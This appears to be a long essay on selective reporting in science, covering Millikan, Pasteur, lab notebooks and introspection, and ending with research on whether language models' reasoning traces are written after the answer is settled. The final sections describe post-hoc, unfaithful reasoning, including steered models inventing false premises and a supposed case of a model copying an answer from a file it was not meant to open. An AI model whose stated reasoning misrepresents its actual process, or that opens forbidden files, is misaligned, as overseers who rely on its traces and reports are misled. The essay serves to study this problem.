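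Millikan's value for the charge was $1.592 \times 10^{-19}$ coulombs, about 0.6 percent below the modern 1.602. APS attributes this gap, the main error in his result, to his figure for the viscosity of air. Because the charge varies as $\mu^{3/2}$, a viscosity only 0.4 percent too low would produce a gap that size. The error did not come from the missing drops. It affected every drop alike, so a reader with all 175 could not have spotted it.

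The physicist David Goodstein, in *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2000), defended Millikan's sentence as well as his physics. He pointed out that the paper describes the 58 as the drops on which Millikan had made a complete series of observations, and argued that Millikan left out none of those. This fits the drops Millikan abandoned early, but it fits less well with one from 16 April, which he marked for publication as a fine example of his method and later marked "Won't work", without explanation. The sentence in the 1917 book is harder to defend, because in it he referred to all the drops he had studied.

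That drop was one of two that Millikan excluded after measuring anomalous charges on them. Both carried an unusually high total charge, and physicists have since learned that his method is unreliable for such drops. But neither Millikan nor his readers knew this in 1912. Anyone trying to decide between him and Ehrenhaft, who refused to discard any run, would have wanted to see a carefully observed drop that gave an anomalous result.

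Millikan disclosed another selection. He told readers that he had mostly kept to drops whose timings fell between 10 and 40 seconds, because faster ones were hard to time and slower ones were too easily disturbed. Wilcox, an economist, observes that this selects cases by the very quantity under study, which a pedantic statistician would condemn. Yet in nearly forty years of complaints about the undeclared selection, critics have not objected to this one in the same way. I think they are right to treat the two differently, because readers who know a rule can allow for it.

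### Which vaccine did Pasteur use?

In February 1881 Pasteur announced a vaccine against anthrax, which was killing many French sheep and cattle. He said he had weakened the bacteria by growing them in air at 42 to 43 °C. A veterinarian named Hippolyte Rossignol challenged him to a public trial at Pouilly-le-Fort, near Paris. *Wanted, an Anthrax vaccine* (Smith, 2005) reports that Pasteur's team vaccinated half of 50 sheep on 5 May and again on 17 May, and that all 50 received virulent anthrax on 31 May. When more than 200 observers gathered on 2 June, the vaccinated sheep were alive and most or all of the others were dead.

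The Princeton historian Gerald Geison compared Pasteur's notebooks with his publications for *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995). He found that the sheep at Pouilly-le-Fort had received a different vaccine, which Pasteur's collaborator Charles Chamberland had made by treating the bacteria with potassium bichromate. According to Smith, the notebooks suggest that Pasteur used it because small trials of the air vaccine that spring had been less than conclusive, while the bichromate vaccine was working.

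In writing about the trial, Pasteur implied that he had used the air vaccine. According to Sturdy's review, *Gerald L Geison, The private science of Louis Pasteur*, Geison thought Pasteur did not want to share the credit with Jean-Joseph Henri Toussaint, a rival who had tried to make an anthrax vaccine with antiseptics. Geison considered it normal for scientists to leave out results, and even to explain away contrary ones, when preparing findings for discussion. He accused Pasteur of deceit in only two episodes, this one and the rabies vaccine.

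Max Perutz, a molecular biologist and Nobel laureate, rejected the charge in *Louis Pasteur*, a hostile review published in The New York Review of Books in December 1995. He argued that Pasteur had never publicly said that air had weakened the trial vaccine, and that there was no deception about the kind of vaccine because bichromate and air both act by oxidising the bacteria. He also denied that Chamberland's method resembled Toussaint's, because Toussaint's carbolic acid killed the bacteria, whereas Chamberland's were still alive, since he weakened them further by passing them through mice. The air vaccine did work. By 1894 farmers had vaccinated 3.4 million sheep, and 1 percent died of anthrax, compared with 9 percent of unvaccinated sheep.

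Geison replied in The New York Review of Books the following April that his own book had raised the possibility that Pasteur thought of bichromate as an oxidising agent. He added that whether carbolic acid kills bacteria depends on its concentration. He mainly complained that Perutz seemed not to mind whether Pasteur's publications were misleading, so long as the vaccines worked. Perutz answered that any bacteria that survived Toussaint's treatment would still have been virulent, while Pasteur's bacteria passed on their weakness when they multiplied.

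The argument continued into 1997, when William Summers of Yale defended Geison in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He said that a historian has to ask how Pasteur understood the two treatments, and that all the evidence suggests Pasteur considered bichromate an antiseptic, quite different from air. Perutz replied that any chemist of the time knew bichromate was an oxidant.

Even if Perutz is right about the chemistry, a veterinarian who read about the trial in 1881 would have believed that Pasteur had shown, in front of 200 people, that the air vaccine protects sheep, but the trial had not tested that vaccine. Two vaccines can both depend on oxidation and still differ in strength or reliability, and Perutz supposed that Pasteur's collaborators chose bichromate because they thought it safer. The later results with millions of sheep are much better evidence for the air vaccine than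 the trial could have been, but they weren't available in 1881.

The German bacteriologist Robert Koch complained in 1882 that Pasteur reported only what favoured him and described his vaccines too poorly for anyone to repeat the work (quoted in Cavaillon and Legout, 2022, *Louis Pasteur*). Readers can manage without the history of a discovery, but to check Pasteur's results they needed to know what the vaccines contained.

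The rabies dispute is mostly about numbers. In July 1885 Pasteur had doctors inject his vaccine into Joseph Meister, a nine-year-old bitten 14 times by a dog, and afterwards wrote that he had already tested his method on a "large number" of dogs. Cavaillon and Legout, following Geison, count 26 bitten dogs in the experiments up to May 1885. Pasteur had tried three approaches on them, with a success rate of 62 percent, but none was the one he used on Meister. Perutz objected that Pasteur had begun a trial of the newer procedure forty days before treating the boy, and that none of those dogs developed rabies. Cavaillon and Legout say this trial began on 28 May and included 40 dogs, but 20 of them started treatment less than two weeks before Meister did, and rabies can take a long time to appear. Sturdy therefore goes too far in calling the method completely untested on animals, but Pasteur's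 paper would still have led readers to think he knew more about its safety than he did.

### The case for tidying

In *Tell me a story* (2019), Joshua Sanes, a neuroscientist at Harvard, argues that a scientific paper "is not an autobiography", so authors may present experiments in whatever order makes the argument clearest and need not explain why they really did them. He recalls giving up on an article that read like a lightly edited lab notebook, though he says it was probably full of useful information. But he insists that authors present any results that call their conclusions into question and explain why the conclusions still hold.

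This is close to Reichenbach's view of a published proof. A paper is an argument for other people to check, which they can do without retracing the author's steps. *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories* (2024) quotes Schickore's description of how authors replace the steps they took with operations they can show to be valid. The replacement is often more useful than the original. Krebs's readers could add ornithine to slices of liver and measure the urea, regardless of why he had tried it.

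Much of what authors leave out would help almost nobody. In *Addressing selective reporting of experiments through predefined exclusion criteria*, Neves and Amaral (2020) criticize selective reporting but accept that hardly anyone wants to hear about tissue that failed to stain or a contaminated culture. Sometimes, though, the missing information would help other researchers. *Hidden* (2024) describes how its authors paid a specialist laboratory to breed mice whose embryos they could sort by sex. The mice did not breed in sufficient numbers, and the authors never published the failure. This omission doesn't make any published result less reliable, but another group may now spend money on the same idea.

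A tidied account is a bigger problem for readers who study how discoveries happen. *The controls that got out of control* (2025) describes five discoveries that began when a control experiment gave the wrong result. From conversations at conferences, its author suspects there are many others, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal because papers rarely report events in the order they happened.

### What a reader needs to know

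The number of attempts can change the meaning of a result completely. Suppose a laboratory tests a drug that does nothing, and counts as a success any result that chance alone would produce 5 percent of the time. The probability of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 5 percent for one attempt, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for twenty. A paper that describes only the successful attempt would look the same in all three cases.

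Reasons for exclusions matter too, because a researcher who dislikes a result can nearly always find something wrong with the experiment. Neves and Amaral give examples: someone had complained about that vial of antibody, the animals seemed stressed that day, the student was not good at surgery. Any of these might be true, but researchers look for them mainly when an experiment has given an unwanted result. Neves and Amaral compare this with the Texas sharpshooter, who shoots first and then paints the target around the bullet hole, except that the researcher moves the target away from a shot that has already landed.

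Neves and Amaral recommend deciding before an experiment what would make it invalid, using criteria that don't depend on the size of the effect. A laboratory that measures RNA, for example, can set a minimum purity for its samples. Neves and Amaral help run the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, in which more than 60 laboratories are repeating 60 to 100 published experiments, and they require each laboratory to set such thresholds before it starts. Where this is impractical, a researcher can publish all the data, or let an expert who has not seen the results decide what to exclude, as physicists commonly do. Pasteur sometimes did nearly the opposite. According to Summers, he gave his assistant Louis Thuillier explanations to use whatever the outcome of a swine vaccine trial, before the trial took place.

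Under these rules, "Brownian came in" could be a good reason to exclude a drop and "Too high by 1%" could not. The distinction matters even though Millikan's judgement was so good, because an investigator's expectations can be wrong. Allchin gives an example from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould of a nineteenth-century investigator whose wrong expectations led him to exclude data that did not fit them. When comparing the skulls of different races, he left many Hindu skulls out of his Caucasian sample because they were small and therefore, he thought, unrepresentative.

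A paper can also conceal when the author thought of the hypothesis, which was Howitt and Wilson's worry. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A hypothesis made up to fit the data will agree with them, so the agreement is not a test. Getting ideas from data is fine, provided that readers know which ideas came from there and still need testing.

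Respected scientists have given advice that comes close to recommending misleading accounts. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture by Dorothy Bishop, quotes guidance telling authors to treat a dataset as a jewel to "cut and polish" and to leave out their wrong guesses. Sanes tells authors to start with the answer and then work out "what the question should have been". This can be a good way to explain a finding, but unless the author says that the question came afterwards, readers may assume the result was predicted. Bishop's lecture adds that students who read about one confirmed prediction after another conclude that they must be incompetent when their own experiments fail. Some journals now review a study's plan before there are any results, partly to prevent these problems.

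### What scientists say in interviews

One way to look for the missing history is to ask the scientists. The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay did so for *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), comparing biochemists' papers with interviews about the same work. In the papers, conclusions followed from experiments, but in the interviews the biochemists talked about hunches, personalities, rivalry and luck. One remembered the head of his laboratory excitedly pulling him out of a seminar to explain a new idea in half a minute. The published paper introduced the idea as one suggested by experimental results.

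The interviews had biases of their own. The biochemists tended to attribute their own views to the evidence and their opponents' errors to stubbornness or ambition. Gilbert and Mulkay therefore thought that sociologists should study how scientists' descriptions of their work vary with the occasion, rather than treat the interviews as the true story and the papers as a cover for it. If they were right, readers can still reasonably expect a paper to include the facts that bear on its conclusion, but not the one true history of the research.

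### A test for omissions

A tidied account misleads its readers if restoring what the author omitted would change what they should believe about the result, such as the size of an effect, its margin of error, the conditions in which it holds or the strength of the evidence for it. An omission is harmless if restoring it would change only the story of how the author reached the result.

Newton's particles of light, Meselson's mixed-up tubes and whatever made Krebs try ornithine are part of the history of how the work was done. The drops Millikan left out make almost no difference to his value for the electron's charge, but they change the margin of error, and in 1913 they would have been relevant to the argument about subelectrons. The use of bichromate changes which vaccine the Pouilly-le-Fort trial supports. HARKing leaves out the fact that the hypothesis came from the data, and a reader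 who knows this should have less confidence in the hypothesis.

The test is easier to apply a century later than at the time. Authors have to decide what is relevant while hoping that their result is right, and readers usually don't know that anything is missing. That is the best argument for deciding in advance what to exclude, and it is also why a false assurance does more harm than silence. Millikan told his readers that he had left out no drops. If he had written that he left out 49 and explained why, they could have judged his reasons.

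The test also depends on what the reader counts as the result. A proof is still valid if it came after a thousand failed attempts, but anyone using it to judge how good a mathematician or an AI system is at finding proofs needs to know about those attempts. For people who read a reasoning trace to find out why a model gave its answer, the steps that led to the answer are the result. Omitting a single line could mislead someone investigating whether the model copied the answer from a file it was not supposed to open.

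## How far can a notebook itself be trusted?

The cases against Millikan and Pasteur rest on their notebooks. Holton and Geison could show that a publication misdescribed the work only because they trusted the earlier notebooks more. That trust is usually reasonable, but a notebook's owner also chose when to write in it, what to include and what to throw away.

Seventeenth-century bookkeepers used a "waste book" to jot things down as they went, and later copied a selection into the formal ledger. Aghayeva explains that Newton's Waste Book began as his stepfather's collection of notes on scripture, and that Newton filled it with mathematics and sketches of experiments from 1664. Historians call both kinds of document notebooks, and a notebook that looks like a waste book may actually be a selection copied out later, like a ledger.

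### Faraday, Joule and Pavlov

Faraday advised recording results at once, not only because memory is poor but also because writing them down may raise an important question, and by the evening it is too late to go back to the apparatus and check. But he doesn't seem to have followed his own advice. His handwriting is very neat, he made few corrections, and the pages have no chemical stains. The historian Otto Sibum, writing in the volume that Holmes and colleagues edited, thought many entries looked like "the diary of a Victorian gentleman" at the end of an exciting day. The philosopher Joseph Agassi had earlier suggested that the notebook was a fair copy of rough notes that no longer exist.

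The delay probably did little harm to the results, since Faraday kept the failures and inaccurate measurements that someone tidying for appearance would have dropped. It matters more for the order of small steps within a day and for his reasons. Someone writing in the evening already knows how the afternoon's experiment turned out, so an idea prompted by the result can easily appear in the entry as the reason for doing the experiment. That entry would contain retrofitted logic even though the notebook was private. Faraday also had a bad memory, and more than once he repeated an experiment because he had forgotten doing it.

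The main notebook does not contain all of Faraday's thinking, either. Early in his career he put speculations in separate "idea books", which he did not date and sometimes altered long afterwards. Later he used slips and sheets of paper that referred to notebook entries by number, and he repeatedly sorted the slips as he planned papers. A psychologist copied the entries listed on one of these sheets and laid them out in order, but the result was not very informative. The sheet made sense only when he read each entry along with the ones around it, and Faraday would also have remembered the experiments.

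The physicist James Joule, who worked on heat and electricity in the same period, kept a very different notebook. Aghayeva, again following Sibum, says Joule seems to have made his entries as he took the measurements. They run to more than 400 pages from 1843 to 1858 and consist mostly of numbers and calculations. A typical entry gives the date, the weather and a brief statement of purpose, with almost nothing about how he designed the experiment. Joule had worked in brewing, and his biographers suspect he learned the habit of recording figures immediately there. Brewers had to enter the quantity of malt in an excise book before adding water, which left them little room to adjust the figure afterwards.

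Joule's notebooks are better evidence than Faraday's of what happened at a particular moment, but much worse evidence of why. Joule was probably writing only for himself, so he could leave out the explanation.

In Ivan Pavlov's laboratory, assistants kept the notebooks, but Pavlov's ideas guided the work. As a young physiologist, he had kept his own notebook, a thick volume of procedures, comments, sketches and first drafts of articles. In 1891 he became head of a large division at the Institute of Experimental Medicine in St Petersburg, where he gave each assistant a research question and a dog. The assistant's notebook recorded that dog's operations and treatments. Pavlov told assistants to write down procedures, behaviour and measurements, and to leave interpretation to him. He gave his interpretations at meetings and in conversation, and eventually in articles.

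For years Pavlov kept no notebook himself and relied on his memory. Five pocket books survive from later decades, with ideas for experiments among the addresses, reminders and political comments. A historian can learn in detail what happened to a given dog in the 1890s but has no daily record of what Pavlov made of it. The rule against interpretation presumably kept the assistants' theories out of the data, but it also separated the observations from the thinking about which observations to make.

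Newton's discarded data present a simpler difficulty, since historians can only study the notes that an owner chose to keep or forgot to destroy.

### Working on paper

Weiner's *Interview of Richard Feynman* (1973) includes a short argument about whether research notes are a record at all. Charles Weiner, a historian, was asking about Feynman's research since 1965. Feynman could not remember much, so they got out four loose-leaf notebooks. When Weiner called them a record of Feynman's day-to-day work, Feynman objected that he had done the work on those pages. Weiner suggested that Feynman had done the work in his head and recorded it on the pages. Feynman rejected this too, insisting that physics of this kind has to be done on paper.

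Feynman was talking about what the writing was for. Nobody can hold a long calculation in mind, so each line on the page is the starting point for the next. The scratchpad that Nye and colleagues gave their models has the same function. But Weiner had a point too, because the pages someone has worked on are a record of what that person wrote, whether or not anyone meant to keep one. They can't show any step that Feynman took in his head between two lines.

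The notebooks were very useful to both men. In the summer of 1965, in Aspen, Colorado, Feynman was teaching himself the physics of strong interactions, the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. A student had told him about a serious problem. A theorem predicted that protons and antiprotons should become equally likely to collide with a target as their energy grows without limit, but the measurements did not seem to show this trend. Feynman began working on the problem on 5 June. By 8 June he had plotted the data differently, found straight lines that could meet at infinite energy, and concluded that there was no problem. He did not publish the plots because he didn't know that hardly anyone else had realised this. Without the notebook, there would probably be no record of the episode.

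The same pages also show how a notebook can mislead. Feynman found one that he had dated January 1965 and decided it must be from 1966. He had filed some pages by problem, so work from 1967 might come before work from 1965. He also said he had dated his pages because of Weiner, a historian who had interviewed him some years earlier, so Weiner had influenced the documents he later read.

A single notebook can also have several uses. *Davy's Notemaking* (2024) identifies three in the notebooks of Humphry Davy, the chemist who first employed Faraday: experimentation, projection and preservation. Only preservation is record-keeping in the ordinary sense.

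Holmes found something similar in the drafts of Lavoisier's published papers. Schneider (2017), in *QOTD*, quotes from Holmes's 1987 lecture to the History of Science Society, given after he had moved on from Lavoisier's laboratory notebooks to these drafts. Lavoisier gradually worked out his position by rewriting his papers many times. One paper went through at least six drafts in six months or more, and his theory of respiration did not appear until the fifth. Holmes admitted that he could not always tell whether a new idea came to Lavoisier during the writing or afterwards. He thought it mattered more that the ideas were "consequences of the effort to express ideas" and assemble the evidence on paper.

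If Holmes was right, a historian who had only the laboratory notebooks might find the experiments on respiration but not the theory. His argument also softens Medawar's complaint. There is nothing wrong with a paper containing logic that its author lacked at the bench and discovered later at the desk. The logic is retrofitted when the paper presents it as what guided the experiments.

### Can people report their own thinking?

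A scientist who writes down a reason for trying something is reporting on their own thinking. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far such reports can be trusted.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them, and added several of their own. In one, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly all of them denied that it had any effect.

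Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, which is closer to scientific work. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier wandered around the room and casually set one of the cords moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." One of them, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier first gave some people a hint he had found to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said this hint had helped and the moving cord had not.

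Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people often answer such questions as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause. Their best evidence is an experiment with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some students read it with a description of a baby's messy crib, and others read it without. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the passage's impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted almost exactly the effect the first group claimed, so having had the experience gave the first group no advantage in explaining it.

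Krebs's memory of why he tried ornithine and Holmes's rival suggestion could both be explanations of this sort, since both men were looking for a plausible cause more than forty years later.

But Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged a gap in their case. They had questioned people seconds or minutes after the event, but had not tried interrupting them mid-thought or asking them in advance to pay attention to how they thought.

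Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, based their reply on that difference in timing. They proposed that people can report what they are currently attending to, which is held in short-term memory. People who think aloud during a task can say it directly, while people who answer questions later have to retrieve it from long-term memory and, if it isn't there, may fill the gap with an inference. On this account, a shopper who never noticed the position of the stockings had no memory of it to report and could only guess when asked.

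They also pointed to a less familiar result in Maier's study. People who said the pendulum idea came to them in a single step did not remember the hint, while everyone who described more than one step did. This would make sense if a hint that immediately triggers the answer passes through short-term memory too quickly to leave much behind. That explanation works less well for the people who credited the useless hint, because their reports were wrong, not just incomplete. Under Ericsson and Simon's model, those reports would have to be guesses.

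Reports that people made during a task were much more accurate. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated a rule on each trial and then placed the card. Their placement matched the rule they had stated on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon made a similar argument about sudden insight. Nisbett and Wilson had cited the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that an important idea came to him as he put his foot on the step of an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared for it. Ericsson and Simon objected that people often tell such stories many years later. In a 1937 study by Durkin, people thought aloud while they solved block puzzles. Some reported flashes of insight, but Durkin could always find the steps leading up to the idea in what they had said beforehand. A scientist's notebook can likewise show the steps leading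 up to a discovery that the scientist remembers as a flash.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, and often know the intermediate results of their thinking. They doubted that people can observe the process that leads from one result to the next. This suggests that a notebook entry is more trustworthy when it records what the writer saw, measured or planned than when it describes what led the writer to an idea. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but knew of no experimental programme continuing its work.

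Even reports made during a task leave things out. People skip steps that practice has made automatic. They tend not to mention information that leads them straight to the right action, as when a chess grandmaster chooses a move. They also say less, or stop talking, when the task gets difficult. A record of expert thinking may therefore leave out the most where the expert is most skilled or working hardest.

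Writing adds complications that speech does not have. In a creativity test that Ericsson and Simon describe, people who wrote down their ideas differed in the number and kind they produced from people who spoke them aloud, and the researcher linked writing to evaluation and censorship. Other research found that people use compact descriptions and private references when describing things for their own later use, and that finding words someone else will understand takes extra work. Joule's entries look like descriptions meant for himself, while a published paper has to be understandable to others.

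### What a run of entries can show

Holmes (1990) argued in *Laboratory Notebooks* that historians can follow how thought, observation and experiment intertwine over time instead of hunting for the moment of insight, and he used the notebooks of Bernard and Krebs to show how. From a month of entries, a historian can see what the scientist varied and what stayed the same, which results prompted a repeat, and how soon the scientist dropped a disappointing line of work, even if the scientist never described these patterns or noticed them. The method also avoids some of the difficulty Nisbett and Wilson raised, because the historian draws conclusions from what the scientist did.

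The drawback is that two readers may see different patterns. In *Understanding The Microstructure of Science*, Tweney and Hoffner (1987) applied psychologists' methods for analysing thinking-aloud reports to Faraday's notebook for the autumn of 1831, when he discovered that a changing current in one coil of wire produces a brief current in another. The entries cover more than 100 experiments between 29 August and 4 November. Tweney and Hoffner divided the text into single statements and marked each one as an idea, an action or a combination. The coders agreed well on both tasks. But when Tweney and Hoffner classified the actions by type, such as inferring, comparing or using an analogy, they agreed only about 60 percent of the time, and refining the categories did not help. Many of the decisions depended on knowing the physics and what Faraday was trying to achieve.

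They then drew the work as a graph. The line moves right when Faraday observes something new and down when he doesn't. When he realises that an observation was spurious, it jumps back to the last sound one. The graph has very few branches compared with graphs of people solving puzzles in laboratories. Tweney and Hoffner concluded that Faraday had little patience with unproductive lines of inquiry and quickly dropped them. They may well be right, but a notebook he wrote up in the evening would produce a similar graph if he left out the day's small false starts. Tweney and Hoffner considered the order of the entries generally clear but their completeness "very suspect", and thought that keeping a diary very likely changes the work.

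Simon, who had defended thinking-aloud reports with Ericsson, wanted to turn such patterns into computer programs. He argues in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that scientists are problem solvers like anyone else, so discovery needs no theory of its own. KEKADA, the 1988 program that simulates Krebs's work on urea, was one attempt to support this. Kulkarni and Simon say in *The processes of scientific discovery* that Holmes's detailed history made the project possible. Holmes had put the experiments in order and explained what many of them were for, which gave the program a path to follow.

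A program makes its assumptions explicit, which a historian's narrative often does not. But KEKADA is several steps removed from the laboratory work. The notebook left out most of the reasons, Holmes supplied some of them with help from Krebs's memory, and Kulkarni and Simon turned the resulting account into general rules. If the program follows Holmes's account closely, that suggests the account makes sense as problem solving. It can't independently confirm that Holmes was right, because the programmers were trying to match his account.

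A notebook can also be evidence against a model of this kind. Tweney and Hoffner considered an approach from earlier work by Simon and other colleagues, which models a scientist as searching through a tree of possible situations. They found it extremely cumbersome for Faraday, because each new observation opened up new possibilities, so the model would have needed a new tree every few experiments.

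### What makes a notebook good evidence

A notebook is more reliable than a paper or a memoir to the extent that its owner followed certain practices, six of which matter most.

1. The researcher wrote the entries at the time. This guards against forgetting, and also against hindsight, since nobody can adjust a story to fit an ending that has not happened yet.

2. The entries are in order, and a reader can tell that they are. The University of Kentucky's *Good Practices for Laboratory Notebooks* asks for dated entries in a bound book with numbered pages, which makes it hard to move or remove one. The order can also correct the dates. When Feynman doubted his January date, Weiner suggested looking at the next item.

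3. The researcher did not erase anything. Historians know that Millikan first wanted to publish one of his drops because he crossed out the remark and left it legible. Later additions do no harm if they carry their own dates, as some of Feynman's notes on old pages did.

4. The failures are there. Reed College's *Laboratory Notebooks* warns students against a record "whitewashed of mistakes". Without the failures, nobody can count the attempts.

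5. The entries connect to something that the researcher did not compose. In the nineteenth century, instruments began to draw their own traces on paper, and notebooks became partly an index to them. Meselson's films served this purpose when they failed to show the three bands he remembered.

6. The researcher was not writing to persuade anyone. This is a matter of degree, because few notebooks are completely private. Pavlov's assistants knew that he could read theirs whenever he liked.

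These habits give a reader reason to believe what a notebook contains, but they are less help in interpreting what it leaves out. The psychologist Karl Duncker, quoted by Ericsson and Simon, made the same point about thinking-aloud reports in 1945. A gap is evidence only if the owner normally wrote that sort of thing down. Faraday recorded so many failures that if an experiment is missing from his numbered entries, he quite possibly never did it. Joule didn't write about the design of his experiments, but that doesn't mean he gave it no thought. The notebooks on Pavlov's dogs contain no theories because Pavlov had told his assistants not to write any.

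## Is a reasoning trace written before or after the answer is settled?

Faraday probably wrote up his notebook in the evening, when he already knew how the day's experiments had turned out, so the reasons he gave may contain hindsight. A reasoning trace may contain hindsight too. Although a model writes the whole trace before the first word of its final answer, it may have settled on that answer internally before writing any of the trace.

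### Coming first without being the cause

A model's answer can depend on the prompt, the trace or both. In the cafeteria problem that Wei and colleagues used, a model could produce identical text in three ways. It might write that 23 − 20 = 3 and then add 6 to the 3 it has written. It might get 9 straight from the question, with the written working making no difference to the answer. Or it might reach 9 internally first and then write those steps because they lead to 9.

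A post on the forum LessWrong, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, rejects, based on earlier experiments, the simplest picture, in which the question determines the trace and the trace alone determines the answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that reasoning written after the answer is settled may still be faithful, and that other reasoning may not be. A model could settle on an answer and then correctly state why, much as Ericsson and Simon thought people could report a recent thought they still remembered. But readers have less reason to trust a trace that had no effect on the answer.

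### Cutting the trace short

Lanham and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested for post-hoc reasoning by cutting traces short and asking the model to answer immediately. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged about four sentences, which is short by today's standards. The researchers started with no trace, added it back one sentence at a time, and checked at each stage whether the model gave the same answer as it did after the full trace.

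Here are some invented results for traces of four sentences:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra: same answer as with full trace | 40% | 45% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| School science: same answer as with full trace | 94% | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |

In the algebra row, most answers change somewhere along the way, and the third sentence matters most. In the science row, the model nearly always gives its eventual answer before it has any reasoning to read. To reduce each row to one number, Lanham and colleagues measured the area between the curve and the 100 percent line. If $m(x)$ is the share of matching answers when the model sees a fraction $x$ of the trace, the area over the curve is

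$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - m(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

If the algebra points are joined with straight lines, the area under them is $0.25 \times (0.60/2 + 0.55 + 0.40 + 0.10) \approx 0.34$. The same calculation for the science row gives about 0.04. A score of zero would mean that no part of the trace ever changed the answer.

The real scores ranged from 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, to 0.02 on the easier of two sets of school science questions. The trace changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, and less than 10 percent of the time on three of the science sets. A trace can change many answers without improving accuracy much. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, had the second-highest score, 0.26, but accuracy was 42 percent without a trace and 43 percent with one.

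Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes in reasoning traces. In one problem, 30 percent of people own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2 percent. The researchers then had another model change the 24 in the trace to 20. The original model continued from the altered trace and calculated 6 percent. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67 percent, although the correct 7.2 was slightly closer.

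The model clearly calculated with the wrong figure. But it had named its chosen option by the end of the trace, so the final answer only had to repeat it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that this is a general problem with altering finished traces: a model mostly copies the answer stated in the text instead of going through the steps again. When models in the same study were stopped partway through generating a trace, the answer was almost never available early, and it emerged over the intermediate steps. So a model may need its working while it writes, even if its final answer later depends only on the last line.

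How much models depended on the trace also varied with their size. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models relied on the trace less as they got larger and as the sums got easier. A stronger model may therefore have already settled on an answer that a weaker model would need the trace to work out.

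### Reading an answer before the trace begins

Cutting a trace short shows what a model would have answered at that point. Researchers can also use a probe to look for signs of the answer inside the network. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from the model's activations, the long list of numbers that represents each token at each layer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers took the activations at the last token before the trace, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged these over the questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

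$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point in the direction $\mathbf{w}$. Cox and colleagues scored it by AUC, the chance that a random question the model answers yes gets a higher score than a random one it answers no. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The results for the largest Gemma model were:

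| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where the trace helped most. In the other four models, the AUC for that task was even lower, between 0.69 and 0.78. One would expect this if the models worked out much of the answer while writing.

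Cox and colleagues then tried to change the answers by adding a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the model's activations at every token as it wrote. This technique, called steering, flipped answers more often than adding random vectors of the same size, and the difference was clearest in the larger models. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. When steered towards yes, it falsely wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

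In that example, the reasoning was made to fit the steered answer, but this was not the most common result. Another AI model sorted the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 steered, wrong answers. In 47, a false premise supported the conclusion, as with Messi. In 40, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One of these traces states that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejects the statement that they are. Another 108 traces, over half of the sample, had both faults and were simply bad reasoning.

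The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may come from steering the answer directly. Planting an answer also shows only that a model can write a justification for an answer it already has, not how often it does so unprompted. The models were also ordinary chat models. When the researchers repeated the work on GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason, the probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had little more effect than random steering. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace.

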